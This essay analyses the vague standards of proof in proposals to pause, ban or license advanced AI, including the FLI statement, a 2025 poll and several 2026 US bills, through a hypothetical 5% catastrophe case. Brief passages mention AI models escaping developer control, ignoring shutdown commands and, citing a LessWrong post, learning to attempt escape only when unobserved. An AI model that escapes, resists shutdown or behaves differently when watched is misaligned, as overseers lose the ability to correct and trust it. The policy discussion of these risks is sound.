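The letter also asked laboratories and outside experts to use the pause to write safety protocols, and said that systems following them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". A footnote claimed ample legal precedent for this and cited international principles under which AI systems must not "pose unreasonable safety risk". The first requirement concerns how sure people must be that a system is safe, while the second concerns how large its risk may be. Surgeons can be sure beyond a reasonable doubt that an operation kills one patient in 50, but patients may still disagree about whether that risk is reasonable. The letter therefore used the strictest standard of proof in ordinary law but cited in support a principle that sets no standard of proof.

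In October 2025 the institute published a much shorter statement, which by 2026 had more than 134,000 signatures. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until two conditions hold. There must be a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and the public must strongly support building it.

Scientific consensus is a fourth kind of test. It is a social fact about what scientists believe, unlike a theorem, a set of test results or a rule about who loses when doubt remains. Using it has some merit, because most legislators can't judge a technical argument about alignment. Drug law does something similar when it asks what qualified experts could fairly conclude from the trials. But scientists can agree and be wrong, and they can take years to accept good evidence. A law would have to specify which scientists count, whether they include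 employees of AI companies, and how many dissenters would prevent a "broad" consensus. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) explained disagreements among the letter's signatories by saying that full consensus on all the difficult issues wasn't possible. A "broad" consensus requires less agreement than a "full" one, but the remark suggests that it could still take a long time to reach.

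Public buy-in isn't a test of safety, since people could reasonably reject a superintelligence they believed to be safe, for instance because it would take their jobs.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, objected to the statement in a discussion that Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Ball said he would have kept quiet if it had simply said "we shouldn't do this ever". He was worried by the condition "until proven safe", because he didn't see how existing research could go on under it. The statement doesn't contain those words, and Ball had replaced its test of scientific opinion with a demand for proof.

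His worry still applies after the correction, however. Scientists will agree that superintelligence is safe only after a great deal of research. If that research requires building systems close to superintelligence, the prohibition blocks the work that could end it. The critic of "until proven safe" needed this additional premise, that the research requires such systems, to call the ban permanent.

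Mowshowitz, who signed the statement, reads it as forbidding only work with a substantial chance of producing a superintelligence. On that reading, scientists could keep studying weaker systems. The prohibition would become permanent only if they could never learn enough about stronger systems this way, and nobody knows whether they could. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone can ever "prove" a superintelligence safe. He wants the risk reduced to an acceptable level, since never building one would also have major downsides.

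Max Tegmark, whose institute published the statement, answered Ball that people had rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". This is a good defence of signing a statement of principle. But the laws that followed had to specify ages and kinds of work, and a law based on this statement would have to define "consensus".

### What 64% of Americans agreed to

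The institute released a poll alongside the statement. For *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults online between September 29 and October 5, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Respondents read a description of "superhuman AI" that mentioned enormous benefits and extreme risks. When asked how such AI should be developed, 64% gave one of two cautious answers, though the wording of those answers differs between published accounts.

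| Account | What the 64% wanted for superhuman AI |
|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette's report | Never develop it, or do so "only after confirming it can be controlled and made safe" |
| The institute's summary, in its highlights | Not until it is "proven safe and controllable", or never |
| The same summary, further down | Not until there is "scientific agreement" that it is safe and controllable, or never |
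| The institute's press release | Not until there is "scientific agreement"; "never" is left out |

The pollster's wording is probably the best guide to what respondents saw, and it mentions neither proof nor scientific agreement. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) and *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, both from the Future of Life Institute, use different wording. "Confirming" is the vaguest of the three terms. A respondent could have imagined a government test, a mathematical proof or a few years without an accident. "Scientific agreement" happens to match the condition in the institute's statement, so readers of the press release could easily think that the public had endorsed that condition.

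Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that the 64% combines the 30% of respondents who said nobody should ever develop superhuman AI with the 34% who wanted confirmation of safety first. So only about half of the 64% set a condition that a developer could meet.

The summary contains another 64% that is easy to confuse with this one. When respondents rated several policies separately, 64% supported an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until somebody had proved it safe. This condition does mention proof, but doesn't define it. In the same ratings, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development. The two figures add up to 137%, so at least 37% of respondents supported both policies. Some may have wanted a pause followed by slow development, while others may have approved of anything that sounded careful.

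The poll is good evidence that most American adults didn't want companies to build superhuman AI under the conditions of late 2025. Only 5% wanted companies to develop it as quickly as possible. Among respondents who knew most about current AI, 72% gave one of the cautious answers, compared with 49% of those who knew least, so ignorance of AI doesn't explain the opposition. The poll also suggests that the statement's second condition, strong public buy-in, was far from being met.

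But the 64% figure doesn't show which kind of proof people want, or whether they care much about proof. In an earlier US survey, reported in PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI*, 63% agreed that regulation should actively prevent superintelligence, with no exception for systems shown to be safe. Two polls with different questions can't settle the matter, but the similar figures suggest that many people were saying they didn't want superintelligence built. A politician who cites the 64% as support for safety testing is counting the 30% who answered "never", whom no test result would satisfy.

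## How the meaning shifts in arguments about licensing

An official who has to allow or stop a model's release needs a rule for deciding what counts as "proven safe", a phrase that a pollster can leave undefined. In 2026 members of Congress and one AI company drafted several such rules. Two of the five proposals below call for government approval before a release. The other three would give the government some power to stop a model it considers dangerous.

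### Five proposals and where they stand

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced S. 4214, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, in March 2026. It would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed further laws. One of those laws would have to make the federal government review and approve AI products before release, to ensure that they are "safe and effective" and do not threaten, among other things, "the future of humanity". The bill itself doesn't create a licence. Companies could go on releasing models trained in existing data centres, and a later Congress would have to work out how approval should operate. An approval system alone wouldn't end the moratorium, because the bill also requires laws on jobs, wealth and electricity bills, and a clause that expressly lifts the ban on construction.

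In September Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, unveiled a bill that goes much further. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), it would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause work on the most advanced AI systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set safety rules. After that, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) reports that each company building such systems would need a federal charter and would have to open its models, premises and employees to inspection. Under the permanent ban, no evidence of safety could make a superintelligent system legal.

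The *FRONTIER Act* (2026; H.R. 9925), written by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would let companies release models without approval. The largest developers would have to hire a private verifier, licensed by the Commerce Department, to assess whether their precautions are adequate. They count as adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its "catastrophic risk", meaning a "foreseeable and material risk" that the model will contribute to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must happen in one of a few ways, for example because the model helped with a weapon or escaped its developer's control. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

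Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic has circulated, which sets similar thresholds for harm. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, even if Commerce officials decided that a model posed an imminent risk, they would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend it. An Anthropic spokesperson told Politico that the draft represented proposals the company had been making to lawmakers since June, Tom's Hardware reports.

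The newest proposal is the SAFE AI Act, which Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined on November 19. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes safety rules for frontier models, fines for breaking them and emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The three legislators are still asking experts for advice on the bill's wording.

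The midterm elections have changed the prospects of all five. In their *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Any bill that hasn't passed before the new Congress meets in January will lapse and would have to be reintroduced. Democrats will still be well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto from President Trump, who has resisted more oversight of AI.

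Trahan is already reworking the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to her changes. Lau and colleagues say the changes concern state laws, incident reports, and AI that helps build new AI.

| Proposal | What must be shown? | By whom? | How strongly? | What happens if it is not shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 4214 | That products are "safe and effective" and do not threaten humanity's future, among other things | Open | Open | No new data centres. A later law would settle what happens to products. |
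| Sanders and Casar | Whatever the new department's rules require. Superintelligence has no route to approval. | Presumably the developer, as the applicant | Open in the sponsors' summary | No release |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | That the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" | The Secretary of Commerce | "Adequate evidence" | The model can be sold |
| Anthropic's draft | That the model poses a foreseeable and imminent danger | The Commerce Department, to a judge | Open in press accounts | The model can be sold |
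| SAFE AI outline | For an emergency stop, "a serious and immediate danger" | Open in the announcement | Open in the announcement | Open in the announcement |

### A 5% chance of catastrophe

Suppose a leading company wants to release a new model. Its evaluators and the government's agree that the model has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe within a year, and they can't think of any test that would narrow the estimate. Since nobody disputes the evidence, only a difference in the rules could change whether the model is released.

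S. 4214 would not affect the release, because it would only stop construction. The approval law it calls for might affect it, depending on the kind of catastrophe. A reviewer who weighed benefits against risks, as the FDA does with drugs, could approve a very useful model despite a 5% chance of a billion-dollar loss. If the 5% was a chance of human extinction, a reviewer could hardly find that the model did not threaten the future of humanity. The bill gives little guidance on cases in between, such as a cyberattack that kills a thousand people.

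Under the Sanders and Casar bill, the model would stay off the market until the new department approved it. The model would pass easily if the department required a catastrophe to be less likely than not, but would fail if it required 99% confidence that none would occur. In their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar promise "clear rules and model review processes" but don't set a standard. If officials couldn't decide how to judge the 5%, the company would have to wait.

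The company might also have to show that its model was not a superintelligence. The ban covers any system capable enough to disempower humanity. If the evaluators' 5% is the chance that the model has that capability, officials would have to decide whether that chance is enough to make the model illegal. The summary contains no rule for doubtful cases. If the company had to prove that the model lacked the capability, a high standard of proof could extend the ban to models that probably lack it.

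Under the FRONTIER Act, the company could release the model without waiting for anyone's verdict, as long as it published a report on the model and its risk assessments by the day of release. Its verifier would have to judge whether the benefits outweighed the risk. If the model brings its full benefit 95% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 5%, it meets the formula's threshold for release whenever the harm is less than 19 times the benefit.

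That leaves a lot of room for disagreement. The benefits of a popular model could easily outweigh a 5% chance of $1 billion in damage, which is an expected loss of $50 million. Very few products would justify a 5% chance of a pandemic that kills a million people, an expected loss of 50,000 lives. The bill directs verifiers to consider the probability and size of both benefits and risks, but it provides no method for comparing lives with money or scientific progress. It also treats each model separately. If five companies each released a model with a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe within a year, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year would be about 23%.

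After an unfavourable verdict, the verifier would recommend corrections, and the company would have 14 days to describe what it had done or intended to do about them. The model wouldn't automatically be taken off the market. The bill would fine a company that refuses to hire a verifier, withholds records or doesn't reply. It has no specific fine for releasing a model whose risks outweigh its benefits, although it directs officials to write rules on when corrective action is compulsory.

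To stop the model, the Secretary of Commerce would have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk". In ordinary English, this suggests that a disaster is about to happen, which doesn't fit well with a 5% chance spread over a year. But the bill defines the phrase as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, only the risk has to be present or impending, and the disaster itself can be months away. The Secretary could then suspend the model today if a 5% risk is "material". The bill sets no probability at which a risk becomes material, so a 5% risk might or might not qualify.

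If the company asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supported the order. The Secretary would have to show a risk of catastrophe but would not have to prove that the catastrophe was likely, and the evidence for a 5% chance may be excellent. A court could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. The bill permits a suspension but never requires one, so the Secretary could also do nothing. Two Secretaries could read the same evaluation and make opposite decisions that were both legally defensible.

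A suspension would also be hard to maintain. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days and a final order at most 90. Each renewal requires a new written finding based on the facts at the time. To keep the model off the market for the whole year, the Secretary would have to renew the final order three times, each time without stronger evidence than before.

Anthropic's draft would keep the model on the market unless a judge ordered otherwise, and the press accounts don't mention how strongly the judge must be convinced. Under the ordinary civil standard, "more likely than not", a 5% chance of catastrophe would be far too low if Commerce had to show that a catastrophe would happen. If Commerce instead had to show that a serious danger exists, the evaluators' agreed estimate might be enough. Business Today paraphrases the draft as requiring that the model pose a "foreseeable and imminent danger".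 That seems closer to the second claim, but a judge might well think that a danger spread over a year isn't imminent.

The two drafts also differ in who bears the risk during the dispute. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary must normally warn the company and give it a chance to respond and fix the problem before suspending a model, but can skip this step if the danger is too imminent. The Secretary doesn't need a court's permission in either case, so a mistaken provisional order could cost the company up to 45 days of sales before the Secretary had to make a full finding. Under Anthropic's draft, the model would presumably stay in use until the judge ruled. If that took three months and the danger was spread evenly over the year, the public would bear about a quarter of the year's risk in the meantime, or a little over 1%. Most people would prefer the court to go first for an ordinary product,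 but the case for suspending the model during the dispute gets stronger as the possible catastrophe gets larger.

The SAFE AI announcement is consistent with either result. Maloy wants companies to be able to show that "they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use. If that phrase became the legal standard, the company in this example would meet it, because it ran every test that anyone could suggest, even though the answer was 5%. Officials could then use the emergency power only if a 5% chance within a year is a "serious and immediate danger". It is certainly serious, but "immediate" raises the same problem as "imminent".

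### Drug approval and the future of humanity

Supporters of licensing often use drug approval as their model. The comparison is useful if they want companies to submit evidence and wait for a decision. Its meaning shifts if they call for "an FDA for AI" and then expect the agency to guarantee that nothing terrible will happen, because the FDA doesn't guarantee that for drugs.

S. 4214 borrows "safe and effective" from drug law, but the same clause also requires that products do not threaten the future of humanity. Drug trials don't test for such a threat, and drug reviewers don't have to rule it out. A reader who knows how the FDA works will expect the future AI agency to accept known risks in exchange for benefits. Another reader could take the end of the clause to mean that the agency will approve only products that carry no risk of catastrophe.

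It is also hard to say what "effective" means for a chatbot. The FDA asks whether a drug works for the condition named on its label. People use the same chatbot to fix a spreadsheet, practise Spanish and ask about a rash, and it may be good at two of these and bad at the third. An agency could require AI companies to list the uses for which they claim a model works, as drug companies do. But doctors can prescribe drugs for conditions that aren't on the label, and people would use chatbots for unlisted purposes far more often.

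In the bill's defence, it only describes the purpose of a law that others would write later, and that law could contain two standards. The agency could judge everyday harms as the FDA judges side effects, and set a much stricter limit for catastrophes, with no allowance for how popular the product is. That system would be coherent and would borrow only the parts of drug approval that work for AI. But "safe and effective" makes the two standards sound like a single one that the country already has. The wording also gives opponents some grounds to say the bill demands certainty, which they would not have against the FRONTIER Act's "adequate evidence".

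### When a passed test becomes proof of safety

Supporters of testing sometimes move from saying that officials will test AI systems to saying that the systems will be safe. A recent example is the press release for the Sanders and Casar bill, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. It promises to pause advanced AI until the country has "rigorous federal testing and oversight to ensure AI does not harm humanity". But a government can test a system rigorously and still not know whether it is safe, as in the 5% case. According to Scripps News, the pause would end once the department had its staff and rules, which could happen before anyone had tested a model.

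"Ensure" may only state the purpose of the testing, and the rest of the plan is more careful than this sentence. Companies would still need approval for each advanced system after the pause. Sanders and Casar also want the new agency to monitor frontier systems at every stage and to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as ignoring a command to shut down. They would hardly need this if they thought that passing a test proved a system safe. The bill doesn't depend on the sentence, which summarizes it badly, but the sentence could still do harm if voters came to believe that the danger was over when the pause ended.

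The FRONTIER Act deals with this mistake directly. Before licensing a verifier, officials must find that every part of its plan is "adequate to ensure" acceptable precautions in the models it assesses. The bill also provides for failure, even though "ensure" sounds like a guarantee. Officials must revoke a verifier's licence if models it verified turn out to have inadequate precautions, unless the verifier had found the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. If new information invalidates a favourable assessment, the verifier has seven days to report this.

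The word "licensed" could still mislead people. The FRONTIER Act licenses verifiers, not models. Companies that spend at least $1 billion on AI and have more than $50 million in revenue over three years must also file a yearly disclosure statement before they may develop or operate a frontier model. The statement mostly covers who owns the company and whom officials should contact. A company could truthfully advertise that it was registered with the government and that a federally licensed verifier had assessed it, even if the verifier's report was damning.

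The audits also check different things. Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, which supports the bill, explains that an outside auditor would check whether a large developer had followed its own safety framework. Only the very largest developers would have a licensed verifier judge whether their practices were good enough. If a large developer below that top tier had a framework that allowed it to release models with a 5% chance of catastrophe, it would pass the first kind of audit as long as it followed that framework. Federal minimum requirements might rule out such a framework, but officials haven't written them yet.

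Even a record of good behaviour in use can mislead. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers what would happen if every escape by a model had to be reported. Developers would have a good reason to stop escapes. The post says they could train the model not to want to escape, or they could accidentally teach it to try only when nobody is watching. Officials would receive fewer reports in both cases. The post still supports mandatory reporting because it puts some pressure on companies to slow down, and warns only that it "isn't an alignment guarantee".

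### Should a law leave the standard vague?

Lawmakers may have good reasons to leave words like "material" and "adequate" undefined, one being that vague wording helps people with different aims work together. Jacobs, a California Democrat, introduced the SAFE AI outline as a way to stop an industry from policing itself. Maloy, a Utah Republican, stressed clear rules for companies and room for states to set their own safeguards. If they had needed to agree first on the exact probability at which the government may shut down a model, they might never have published anything. The FRONTIER Act shows how easily changes to the details can strain such a partnership, although the reported changes that Obernolte hasn't accepted concern other matters, such as state laws.

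Another reason to leave the choice of tests to an agency is that it can update them. Nobody in 2026 knows which tests will be informative in 2030, so a law that named today's tests would soon require companies to pass obsolete ones. The FRONTIER Act requires officials to review their rules for developers at least once a year, and lets them revoke a verifier's licence if new technology has made the verifier's methods useless. The same flexibility in drug law helped the FDA move from expecting two trials towards often accepting one.

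A precise number might also be less useful than it looks, because the evaluators' 5% is a judgement and other competent people might have put it at 2% or 10%. If the law set the limit at 4%, the company would have a strong incentive to look for evaluators whose estimate fell below it.

The main problem with a vague word is that it leaves the decision to whoever applies it. Under the FRONTIER Act, that is the Secretary of Commerce, whom the president appoints and can dismiss. A president who thinks that AI companies exaggerate the danger could appoint someone who never finds a risk imminent, and the next president could appoint someone who finds imminent risks everywhere. Business interests could also affect the decision. Lau and colleagues report that in November House Democrats began investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with the family of the current Secretary, Howard Lutnick,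 had influenced his decisions. The investigation alone does not show that they did, but the vaguer the standard, the harder it would be for anyone to show that a Secretary had misapplied it.

Companies also benefit from clear rules. The Institute for Law & AI argues that, whether or not the export controls on Anthropic's Fable model were wise, the Commerce Department imposed them without due process, using powers that were not designed for frontier AI. The institute wants legislation to replace this kind of improvisation. By that standard, even a loosely worded bill like the FRONTIER Act is an improvement, because it requires the Secretary to give written reasons, hold a hearing if the company asks for one and state what would end the suspension.

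Vague wording also lets supporters and opponents describe the same proposal differently. Casar told reporters, "No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT." Whether he is right depends on the sponsors' definition of superintelligence, which has varied. The sponsors' one-page summary covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their press release covers only systems that exceed human performance across most domains. An opponent who read the summary could argue that the ban would soon apply to ordinary chatbots, while a supporter who read the press release could call that scaremongering.

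The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) correctly states that the Secretary "bears the burden of justifying the order", but it omits the standard of proof, "adequate evidence". Without that standard, a reader might think the burden is as heavy as in a criminal trial or as light as a formality.

The FRONTIER Act uses a standard of proof that courts know well for suing a verifier, but it doesn't define the standard for suspending a model. Under the bill, if a verifier approves a dangerous model and somebody dies, the family can sue the verifier only for wilful misconduct. They must prove this by "clear and convincing evidence", which is stricter than "more likely than not".

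The arguments for vagueness are good reasons to leave open what evidence is required, but much weaker reasons to leave open who carries the burden of proof and what happens while safety is uncertain. An agency can learn from experience which tests predict trouble, but not whether the public or the company should bear the risk in the meantime. That is a choice about values, and voters can hold legislators responsible for it.

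If a law doesn't make that choice clearly, the outcome may depend on practical accidents. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, examines a framework in which CAISI, a federal testing centre, must evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline. The institute points out that such a rule would bind companies only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. If CAISI were short of testers, the 5% model could reach the market before anyone had calculated that figure.
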